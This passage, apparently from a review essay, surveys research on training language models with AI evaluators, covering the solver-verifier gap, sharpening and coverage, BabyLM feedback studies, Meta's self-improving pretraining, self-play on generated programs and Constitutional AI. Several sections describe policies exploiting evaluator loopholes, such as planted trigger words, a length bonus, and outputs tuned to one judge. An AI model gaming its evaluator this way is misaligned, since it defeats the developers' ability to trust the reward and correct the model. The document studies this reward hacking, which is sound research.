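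The weak point is the assumption that $Y$ stays positive. In the loophole example, $Y$ starts at about 0.69, but training quickly removes the ordinary mistakes, so the loophole accounts for a growing share of those that remain. After four rounds, the evaluator accepts 92% of the remaining wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. $Y$ is then slightly negative, and accuracy starts to fall. A developer who tested the evaluator only before training would have found it good and missed this problem.

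Experiments with planted errors agree with this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" made training collapse, while some other triggers only made it plateau at poor performance. When the checker made the "python" error 80% of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. The toy example has a similar threshold, since a loophole that works less than 90% of the time becomes less common relative to correct answers.

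Errors that nobody planted may do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The faulty programs did not spread in any of the three model families, as the theory predicts for positive $Y$. But in two of the families their share stayed flat instead of shrinking, which looks more like the 66% ceiling than the climb to 90%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review of such studies, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while false acceptances that the policy can exploit lead to a plateau or a collapse. It adds that random errors also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

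### How large the gap is in real models

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested seven generations of open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all of which had only been pretrained. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

With some verification prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The trend was clearest when the model reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 1 to 10. With that prompt, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though Song and colleagues present the linear relationship as a conjecture. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Asking the model to label the answer correct or incorrect, and using the probability of "correct" as the score, was less dependable, and some medium-sized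 models had no positive gap with this method. The smallest models had no positive gap with almost any method, even though they answered some of the questions correctly.

A later experiment, in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), found a similar minimum. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% on a set of logic puzzles, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31% relative to its starting accuracy. The paper suggests that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts carry more signal than noise.

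Different prompts also catch different mistakes. Song and colleagues found that verdicts from different methods correlated only weakly. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, two methods used separately gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points, while keeping only the answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7 points. Because a single model supplied both verdicts, this result gives some support to Branwen's suggestion that several evaluators can beat one even if they learned from the same data.

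When one model wrote and another judged, the gap grew with the evaluator's pretraining compute and shrank with the writer's, because a stronger writer makes mistakes that are harder to spot. This is a problem for training a new model on an older model's judgments, since the same evaluator becomes less useful as the new model improves.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o and confirmed that strong models' errors are harder to detect. But they found that a more capable evaluator helped most reliably on problems of medium difficulty. When a strong model wrote the answers, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes did no better as an evaluator than a model with 7 billion parameters, since neither helped much.

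Newer models also complicate the finding that self-evaluation improves with scale. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured gain as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers (66% minus 30% in the worked example). Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained from judging their own answers, but Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which had been trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already get this gain by checking their work as they answer. They found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older families.

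Evaluators worked better when judging a model from another family, and the gain was larger when the two models wrote less similar solutions. An evaluator that resembles the policy is more likely to accept its wrong answers, which raises the 20% in the worked example and probably also makes the errors more fixed. This is a problem for closed loops, in which the evaluator is the policy itself or a copy of it.

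### Facts and puzzles

The gap depends on the task as well as the models. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, Song and colleagues' Qwen-2 models reached up to 41% accuracy, but the gap stayed below one point at every model size. They attribute this to models being unable to recognise facts they never learned. Lu and colleagues likewise found smaller gains on tests of knowledge than on mathematics and logic.

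Even when answers are easy to check in principle, a model must have learned to check them before it can improve by filtering its answers with its own verdicts. A completed Sudoku takes seconds to check, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models improved substantially this way. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, while the version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing.

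Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, revised the result on factual recall. They invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating them. The models could tell a true statement of a new fact from a false one before they could produce the fact when asked. With more training the gap usually closed. So a gap on facts does exist, but only while the model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it and too seldom to recall it. Training on unrelated facts could reopen the gap, because recall faded faster than recognition. When the researchers changed the answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, which would be a problem in an evaluator.

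Davidson and colleagues found that large commercial models can also judge some answers more reliably than they can produce them. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it could judge its own guesses that well, discarding the ones it rejected would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87% among those that remained. It probably can't, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in the test, while a model's own wrong guesses already seem plausible to it. They did not test whether training on such judgments could improve the model's answers.

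### Sharpening and the need for coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe what a model could gain by judging itself. A language model can easily compute the probability it gives to any particular response, but finding the most probable response is much harder, and in the worst case there is probably no efficient method. A model can therefore give one response a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it.

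Suppose a model gives 2% probability to one complete, correct solution and spreads the remaining 98% over thousands of wrong ones, none above 0.1%. A single sample is almost always wrong, although the most probable response is right. Sharpening is any training that moves probability towards responses the model already rates highly. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse most closely, the reward is the original model's own log-probability,

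$$r(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

and successful training would turn the 2% into nearly 100%. This is a precise form of Branwen's point about storing computation in a model's weights.

The simplest algorithm samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains on it. That works only if the best response, $y^\star(x)$, turns up among the $N$. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient,

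$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the best response has a 2% chance on every prompt, $C$ is 50. Fifty samples include it 64% of the time, and 150 samples 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and looks up its probabilities needs a number of samples that grows nearly in proportion to $C$. Because $C$ is an average over prompts, a few prompts where the best response is very unlikely can dominate it. If the best response has a 50% chance on 99% of prompts and a one-in-a-million chance on the rest, $C$ is about 10,000.

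This coverage condition expresses mathematically that training cannot reinforce a response the policy never samples, because that response never earns a reward. Rad and colleagues reach the same limit from their equation, in which $p$ stays at 1 if it starts there. The condition is especially hard to meet under the proposal to train a new model from scratch, because an untrained model would almost never produce a good sentence by chance. It would have to improve through partial rewards for gibberish that is slightly closer to English.

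Coverage normally comes from pretraining on human text. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that predicting the next token implicitly trains a model to give good responses a reasonable probability, and that the model inherits this coverage from its training corpus. If that is right, fine-tuning on AI verdicts instead of human judgements preserves the human contribution to coverage, but removing the human text from pretraining would eliminate it.

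Coverage can also shrink during training. When Song and colleagues repeated their loop, the models became more likely to succeed in one or a few attempts, but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) found something similar even with a program that verified every solution exactly, so wrong verdicts are not the only cause. The trained model was better in ordinary use, but the original model did better when both had enough attempts.

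Real training can do better or worse than the theory predicts. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the coverage condition if what the model learns from one response carries over to others in a suitable way. Neural networks generalise like this to some extent. For example, a policy might learn a useful step from an easy problem and then produce a solution to a hard one that it had essentially no chance of producing before.

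The theory guarantees only the response that the model finds most probable, and that response may be wrong. Huang and colleagues give some evidence that it tends to be good. On the MATH benchmark, correct answers from Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini model had noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones, and choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat ordinary decoding across seven models and six tasks. But sharpening also reinforces confident misconceptions, and the danger grows over a long training run. Yang, Xerri and colleagues cite a study in which rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer helped at first but ended in sudden collapse.

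The proofs also assume that the model can represent the sharpened distribution and that the original model serves as a fixed judge. They don't cover loops that update the judge along with the policy.

### Modelling the whole course of training

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how a loop with a changing judge will develop. They track two quantities, both of which should fall as the model improves. The solver's uncertainty, $U_s$, is the average negative log-probability of a response the model writes in one attempt. The verifier's uncertainty, $U_v$, is the same quantity for the response the model selects from several attempts, after discarding those it scored poorly. The difference $G = U_s - U_v$ drives the training:

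$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, while $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap pushes them. With $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$, the solver catches up, the gap shrinks and progress slows down. Both quantities approach their limits exponentially, and the solver's limit is

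$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

where the subscript 0 marks starting values. The gap itself ends at $b/k$, which need not be zero, so a loop can stall while the model is still better at choosing than at writing.

For example, suppose $U_s$ starts at 1.0, $U_v$ starts at 0.6, and $b$ is zero. If training never improves the verifier ($\beta = 0$), the solver ends at 0.6, the verifier's starting value. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 0.2. This model lets the loop pass the verifier's original level, but only because it assumes that practice at solving also makes the AI a better judge.

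Sun and colleagues fitted the curves to ten rounds of training on mathematics. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Among three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, the one that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly and had the least left to gain. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding about reasoning models.

Sun and colleagues then added limited outside help by replacing the model's chosen answers to some prompts with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The theory predicts that the total amount of this help matters but its timing hardly does. They tried supplying it all at the start, spreading it evenly across the rounds, and supplying it all in the eighth round, and the results differed by between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points. The last column below averages the three schedules, and all figures are for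 the training questions.

| Model and questions | Before training | Own evaluation only | With some DeepSeek-V3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

Most of the gain came without outside answers, though some of it may be the improvement in formatting that Song and colleagues warned about. The outside answers helped where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead of the small models. It scored 60% on MATH, compared with 45–49% for the small models after they trained on their own evaluations, but its 91% on GSM8K was barely better than their scores. The outside answers also gave the small models complete solutions to imitate, which contain more information than a verdict.

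The equations describe a pattern but are not derived from how neural networks learn. Many processes that slow down look exponential over ten rounds, so the good fit is weak evidence for this mechanism. More seriously, the model assumes that both solving and judging improve, so it cannot predict a collapse. It also uses low uncertainty as a stand-in for quality. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in these experiments, but a policy exploiting a loophole would also become more certain, so these curves would make it look like a success.

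Self-improvement can fail even when the evaluator is separate and unchanging. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship, where each round generates artificial data, a verifier filters it, and the next fit uses what remains. Over many rounds, the estimate moves towards the line that the verifier uses as its standard. The estimate therefore converges on the truth if that standard is correct, but gets worse if it is badly biased. Early rounds can help even when the verifier is somewhat wrong, because filtering removes noise before the bias dominates. A language model can satisfy a verifier in far more ways than a straight line can, so training could produce behaviour that the verifier accepts but its designers did not intend.

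## Pretraining experiments with AI evaluators

Two small experiments show how serious the coverage problem is for a policy that starts from random weights and what researchers had to add to get around it.

### Reinforcement learning from random weights

*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy from scratch to write questions that would lead to a given answer about a picture, such as "black" for a photograph of a cat. A second model, already trained to answer questions about pictures, ranked possible answers to each question. The policy earned a reward if the intended answer ranked first or, for photographs, near the top.

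Plain reinforcement learning failed with photographs and a vocabulary of 14,810 words. Only 1% of the policy's questions led to the intended answer, and it wrote "Amazing" repeatedly for the cat.

The researchers' remedy, TrufLL, uses an ordinary language model as a filter. At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on the question so far but not the picture. TrufLL removes words whose probability is below a threshold, and the policy chooses among the rest. In the photograph experiment, the threshold was 0.75%, so at most 133 words could remain. With this filter, 34% of the questions led to the intended answer, close to the 38% for a model trained to imitate human questions from the same dataset.

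On photographs, the policy learned little of its English from rewards. The filter supplied most of the grammar, and the policy learned which of the allowed words suited the picture. Martin and colleagues also trained a version meant to work without the filter, but its score still fell from 35% to 7% when the filter was removed. It put only 8% of its probability on words that the filter would have allowed. The policy relied less on the filter for computer-drawn scenes with a vocabulary of 86 words, where removing it lowered the score only from 56% to 50%. Human language also entered through both helper models. GPT-2 had been trained on web text and was given 100 human questions as examples, and the answering model had been trained on the dataset itself.

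In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) first trained their policy on next-word prediction with 70 million tokens of web text, then alternated between more of this training and a communication game. In the game, the policy reads a passage and writes a summary. A fixed "listener" model answers a question about the passage from the summary alone, and the reward measures how much its answer overlaps with the known one. The reward did not rise in any of the four runs, and the policy's output quickly became nonsense.

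The reward did contain some information about language. When the researchers scrambled or cut the original passages, the listener's answers got steadily worse. But removing all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", made them only slightly worse, so the incentive to write grammatically was weak. The policy did learn to raise its reward when it started from a fully pretrained model, partly by copying more. Its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. Adding a length penalty produced telegram-like text instead, and grammar didn't improve in either case.

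These failures are evidence against the strongest version of the proposal, but weaker evidence than they might seem. The policy in the communication game had only 60 million parameters, and Stöpler and colleagues suggest that longer training or a different architecture might help. In both experiments, the reward also depended on whether another model reached a known answer, and near-gibberish almost never helps a model do that, even when it has become closer to English. Neither experiment used an evaluator that ranked two bad strings by how closely they resembled English, as the proposer in *Planning in LLMs* imagined. Such an evaluator would give an untrained policy more feedback to learn from.

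### One million words of feedback

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child hears. In 2025 it had an interaction track, in which a student model could learn from a teacher model's feedback. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) describes the organisers' example, which was still largely imitation. The teacher corrected the student's text, and the student learned to copy the correction and to prefer it to its own version.

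*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) used only scores as feedback. The student, a small GPT-2 model, first learned by imitation, then wrote 331,200 continuations of the same fairy-tale opening. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave each story between 0 and 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. After this feedback, a student that had imitated 90 million words scored higher than one that had imitated 500 million words and received no feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as 1 million words of input and concluded that it had improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of imitation.

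The count of 1 million comes to about three words per story, which matches the three scores, so it seems to exclude even the 16-word opening. Each score has four possible values and carries at most 2 bits, so all the feedback together carries at most about 2 million bits. That is far less information than 410 million words of text contain, and it is strong evidence that relatively few bits can redirect a model that has already learned some language.

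This result isn't evidence that feedback can replace text in general, because the scores only trained the student to continue one opening in a way that one teacher rated highly, whereas the 410 million words taught it about everything in the corpus. The comparison also relied on the same teacher's scores for the same opening. The method needed less text but more computing. The feedback stage took 20 GPU hours, because the student had to write about 20 million words of stories, while imitating 900 million words took less than 10. At that rate, imitating the 410 million words would have taken under five.

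Standard tests, which don't depend on the teacher's preferences, showed much smaller effects. Grammar scores hardly changed. The clearest gain was in entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects through a series of events, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a model trained on conversations between children and adults. When a larger model rated its replies, entity tracking rose from 30.7% to 36.0%, but grammar stayed near chance, at 55%. The gain in entity tracking is more believable because both studies found it. However, the ratings themselves may explain little of it, since a simple reward for replies close in meaning to a teacher's reply raised entity tracking to 34.6%. The ratings also lowered the model's accuracy from 64.3% to 60.6% at telling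 a child's real reply from a random one, the skill closest to the researchers' aim. Training directly on pairs of real and random replies, without AI ratings, raised that accuracy to 68.4%.

Feedback also helped only after the student had learned to imitate enough text. In the storytelling study, a student that had seen only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still gave them almost no points. The reward included a bonus for length, worth up to 29% of the total before a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the student raised its reward this way without writing well. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a student must see between 20 and 50 million words before feedback becomes useful.

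*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the 2025 interaction track beat the models in the ordinary text track. The organisers merged the two tracks for 2026, partly for this reason and partly because too few teams had entered.

### Meta's self-improving pretraining

Tan and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, about ten times the size of the storytelling student. Meta first released their method in January 2026. For each 128-token chunk of a document, the evaluator's candidates can include the original text, another model's rewrite of it, and up to 16 rollouts from the policy.

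Only the safety experiments used the rewriter, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its training rewarded it for copying safe passages exactly and for steering unsafe ones towards something harmless. On safe passages, about 98% of its tokens matched the original, so the rewrite was often identical to the human text.

Tan and colleagues tried two training rules. Their main one was DPO. With $x$ for the preceding text, $y^+$ for the winning candidate and $y^-$ for the lowest-scoring one, the standard form of the loss is

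$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the policy, $\beta$ sets how strongly to separate the two candidates, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The other rule, reward-filtered imitation, ignores the loser and trains the policy to predict the winner token by token:

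$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RF}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues took a policy that had already been through ordinary pretraining and trained it for another 2,000 steps. They ran separate experiments for quality, factuality and safety, and compared each resulting model with the starting model and with a copy that spent the extra steps imitating text.

| Measure | Starting model | More imitation | With an evaluator |
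|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: win rate against the starting model | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factuality score | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety score | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| Standard tests, after training for quality | 47.6 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

The 86.3% win rate calls for some caution because OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was both the evaluator during training and the grader afterwards. The factuality experiment had the same overlap. A policy that had learned to write what this particular model rates highly would score well whether or not people or other models preferred its writing.

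A side experiment helps to estimate how much of the improvement depends on using the same evaluator for training and grading. With eight rollouts per prompt and GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, a policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts won 84.3% of comparisons, while one trained on the verdicts of a smaller, fine-tuned Llama evaluator won 72.1%. Much of the improvement therefore remained when the training evaluator differed from the grader, though the two evaluators had the same instructions and may share some biases.

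The standard tests are more independent because they have fixed answers. In the quality experiment, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 69.1% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 47.9% to 51.7% on choosing a sensible ending to a description. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25%, it rose only from 26.4% to 28.3%. This is roughly what we would expect if verdicts help a model use what it has learned more than they teach it new facts. But a model this small does so badly on MMLU that a modest gain in knowledge probably wouldn't show up in its score.

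The factuality experiment also relied more on human answers than the name "self-improving" suggests. The evaluator checked the policy's continuation against the original human text, which it was instructed to treat as the truth.

### How much the evaluator added

Tan and colleagues also varied the method in the safety experiment, which gives a better idea of what the verdicts contributed. In the table, "ordinary" and "unsafe" describe the text that the policy had to continue.

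| Training method | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, unsafe | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the rewrite | 52.7% | 50.6% | 86.5 |
| Imitate one unjudged rollout | 2.0% | 0.2% | 99.5 |
| DPO, always preferring the rewrite to one rollout | 53.6% | 83.1% | 77.7 |
| DPO, evaluator chooses between the two | 60.2% | 87.2% | 81.9 |
| DPO, evaluator ranks 16 rollouts | 71.1% | 72.0% | 88.9 |
| DPO, evaluator ranks 16 rollouts and the original | 73.6% | 77.7% | 91.1 |

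Without an evaluator, training on single rollouts destroyed the model, which ended up producing meaningless strings of words or symbols. The policy gradient explains why such training has nothing to offer. If every rollout gets the same positive weight, the updates cancel out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = 0$$

Only the random deviations of each batch remain, and they accumulate uncorrected. The ruined model produced meaningless text, which is harmless, so it had the highest safety score, 99.5. A safety score therefore means little without a quality score.

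The evaluator's contribution is clearest from comparing the two DPO methods that use a rewrite and one rollout. Letting the evaluator choose, instead of always preferring the rewrite, added 4 to 7 points on each measure. Most of the further gain on ordinary text came from having more rollouts to choose from.

The last two rows show that removing the human continuation from the candidates lowered quality on ordinary text by only 2.5 points and safety by only 2.2. So at this stage of training, an evaluator that ranked only the policy's own attempts did nearly as well as one that could also choose the human continuation. Human text was still the source of every prompt, and the policy had already learned to write from it.

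All of this made training much slower. Comparing 16 rollouts and the original in pairs takes 136 comparisons for each chunk of 128 tokens. Comparing each rollout only with the original would take 16, but this lowered the win rate on ordinary text from 73.6% to 59.6%. The ordinary model was trained for the same number of steps, but with less computing. Tan and colleagues accept the slower training, arguing that computing will keep growing after the supply of text has run out.

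### Meta's run from scratch

The other main experiment started the same 1.4-billion-parameter model from random weights. It used one rollout per prompt and reward-filtered imitation in place of DPO. The smaller Llama evaluator gave the verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the results.

| Training from random weights | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, unsafe | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the original text | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
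| Imitate the rewrite | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
| Evaluator chooses original or rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
| Evaluator chooses rollout or rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

The rise from 1.3% to 32.4% is large, but these are win rates against the ordinary pretrained Llama model, so the best new model still lost about two times in three. All four models were trained very little. If the batch size was the same as in the main experiments, each was trained on about 690 million target tokens, or one for every two parameters. Ordinary pretraining uses many tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore compares the methods only at the very start of pretraining, and their ranking could change later.

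Imitating the rewrites without an evaluator raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, which was nearly all of the safety gain. The evaluator mainly improved quality, though unevenly. It worked best when choosing between rollouts and rewrites on ordinary text, and between originals and rewrites after unsafe text.

This run doesn't show a model learning language from verdicts either. Early in training, the evaluator mostly chose the rewrites, and the policy learned from them by imitation, with a target for every token. The evaluator began to choose the policy's own rollouts only as they improved. The verdicts determined which text the policy imitated, and early on that text was human writing or a close copy of it.

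These experiments still don't include a comparison with a policy that simply imitates the evaluator's own writing. The closest is imitation of the rewrites, but the rewriter had learned to leave safe passages unchanged. Tan and colleagues report that their 1.4-billion-parameter model beat a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on quality and safety, and they take this as evidence that their model wasn't just absorbing a larger model's abilities. However, the Llama model was a weak baseline on these measures because it hadn't been trained to be safe or to score well with a judge.

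### Human text as the answer key

In a second set of experiments, Tan and colleagues used an evaluator to teach reasoning between pretraining and fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B first inserted short "thoughts" into ordinary documents, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to imitate the resulting text. The Llama model then wrote its own thoughts before continuing a document, and GPT-OSS-120B rewarded it if the continuation matched the original well enough.

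The final tests were mostly mathematics problems with known answers, which avoids the problem of a model grading another model it helped train. All versions received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics before the test. Without the extra stages, the model averaged 12.0% on five benchmarks. Imitating the annotated documents raised the average to 33.5%, and adding the evaluator stage raised it to 37.9%. Longer imitation training without the evaluator stage gave 34.8%. The evaluator's verdicts helped, but most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's written thoughts.

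Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, gained much less from the two stages. Tested without the final mathematics training, it scored slightly lower on school-level mathematics, falling from 90.7% to 89.1%, and about the same on competition problems. Only its score on a test of graduate-level science clearly improved, from 38.8% to 42.5%.

Reinforcement Pre-Training, a method from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, shows that this kind of training doesn't need an AI evaluator. Their model reasons in writing before it predicts the next token of a document, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the human text and 0 if it doesn't. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics texts, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%. Despite the method's name, they started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already been pretrained. The reward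 is harder to exploit than an evaluator's score, but the method uses up human text as imitation does.

### Pretraining on self-made programs

An experiment from September 2026 removed human text from training altogether, without putting an AI judge in its place. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started two small models from random weights. One, the generator, writes computer programs. The other, the learner, tries to predict what the programs print. Each round works as follows:

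1. The generator writes a batch of programs in a minimal language, which can in principle express any computation. The researchers designed it so that every string of instructions runs and always stops.
2. A simulated machine runs the programs. Each prints a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The batch also includes programs from earlier rounds and altered copies of successful ones.
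3. The learner trains to predict each next byte, with the same loss that ordinary pretraining uses.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like the well-rewarded ones.

The difficult part was the reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but a generator could satisfy that by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. This is much like the attack on the teacher that Gwern Branwen expected from a student model. They settled on a measure of learning progress. For the output $y_i$ of program $i$ in round $e$, the reward is

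$$r_i = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor} - \theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

The first term is the gradient of the learner's loss, which shows how its parameters would have to change to predict this sequence better. The second compares the learner's parameters halfway through the training so far with its parameters now, which shows how they have been changing. $P_e$ rescales each parameter's contribution as the optimiser does. The product is large when the learner can still get better at predicting the sequence, and doing so would move its parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. It is small for a sequence the learner already predicts well, because the gradient is close to zero, and for noise, because the gradient points in an unrelated direction.

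The generator soon found programs with recognisable mathematical patterns. By round 512 it had found one that printed the Fibonacci numbers, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Random programs also made much worse training data, so the learning-progress reward improved what the generator produced.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data that it had never trained on, including web text, images, music, speech and computer code. Its loss fell as the computing used for self-play, $C$, increased, following

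$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a floor that more self-play cannot get below. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the computing removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 280 times the computing. Published values for models trained directly on text run from 0.048 to 0.099. That doesn't make self-play the better way to learn English. The exponent describes how fast the loss approaches its floor, and the floor is higher for a model that has never seen any text.

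The learner also learned, to some extent, from examples in its prompt. After enough examples it could reverse a string almost perfectly, and it learned to add two numbers. Self-play worked better than training on artificial grammars for images, music and speech, but worse for text and code. People had designed these grammars to have nested phrases, as languages do.

"Zero data" accurately describes the training updates but not the whole experiment. The researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and two other settings by checking which values gave the lowest loss on web text and DNA. A few settings cannot carry much information about English, but choosing them this way can favour runs that happen to suit natural data. The improvement on images and speech, which the researchers did not use to choose the settings, suggests that this selection was not the main cause of the gains.

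The result only indirectly supports training on evaluators, because no model in the loop judges whether an output is good. The reward measures what is happening to the learner, and running the programs provides exact sequences to predict, much as the rules of Go provide real games. The learner still learns by imitation, with a target for every byte, so it gets more information than a verdict would provide.

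It also shows how a model can become better at predicting human writing without learning anything about the world that the writing describes. Someone who has never heard of Ruth can still guess that a name used twice in a story will turn up again. A learner can acquire that habit from programs that repeat earlier symbols, but no amount of self-play will tell it the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues separate the two in their model of the loss, which in simplified notation is

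$$\text{loss} = E + a\,N^{-p} + b\,K^{-q} + c\,R^{-s}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model, $K$ is the amount of information it has about this particular world, and $R$ is its experience of patterns that occur in many kinds of data. $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large these three became, and the lowercase letters are positive constants. Self-play increases only $R$. The researchers say that facts must come from contact with the world, and they don't present the method as a replacement for natural data.

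Self-play may still reduce how much natural data a model needs. When Cowsik and colleagues used a self-play model as the starting point for ordinary training on images, it needed 421 million tokens to finish learning, while a model starting from random weights needed 588 million. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. On text, the self-play model also reached every level of loss first. The two versions were much closer by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the computing used for self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether self-play would also reduce the data needed at the scale where developers are running short of text.

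## Fine-tuning experiments with a separate AI evaluator

AI evaluators have been used longest in fine-tuning. A pretrained model already gives good answers some of the time, so the evaluator can select them from the start of training. In several of the experiments, people also graded the finished model, a check that doesn't depend on the evaluator's judgments.

### Principles in place of graders

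The best-known early experiment replaced human judgements of a single quality, harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant at Anthropic that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and used them as follows:

1. An assistant that had learned from human feedback to be helpful, but not harmless, answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply.
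2. The same assistant criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a random principle. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label, so a doubtful verdict counts for less than a confident one.
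5. A preference model learns to reproduce these labels, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise the preference model's score.

Crowdworkers then talked to the assistants and compared their replies. They judged the new assistant clearly more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and not much less helpful. But the test gave the AI labels an advantage. Anthropic had collected its human labels earlier, under instructions that probably rewarded evasive answers, and in the final test it told the workers to prefer answers that engaged with the request. The researchers could adapt the AI labels to this new aim just by writing it into the principles. So the result is better evidence that AI labels are easy to update than that a model judges harm better than people do.

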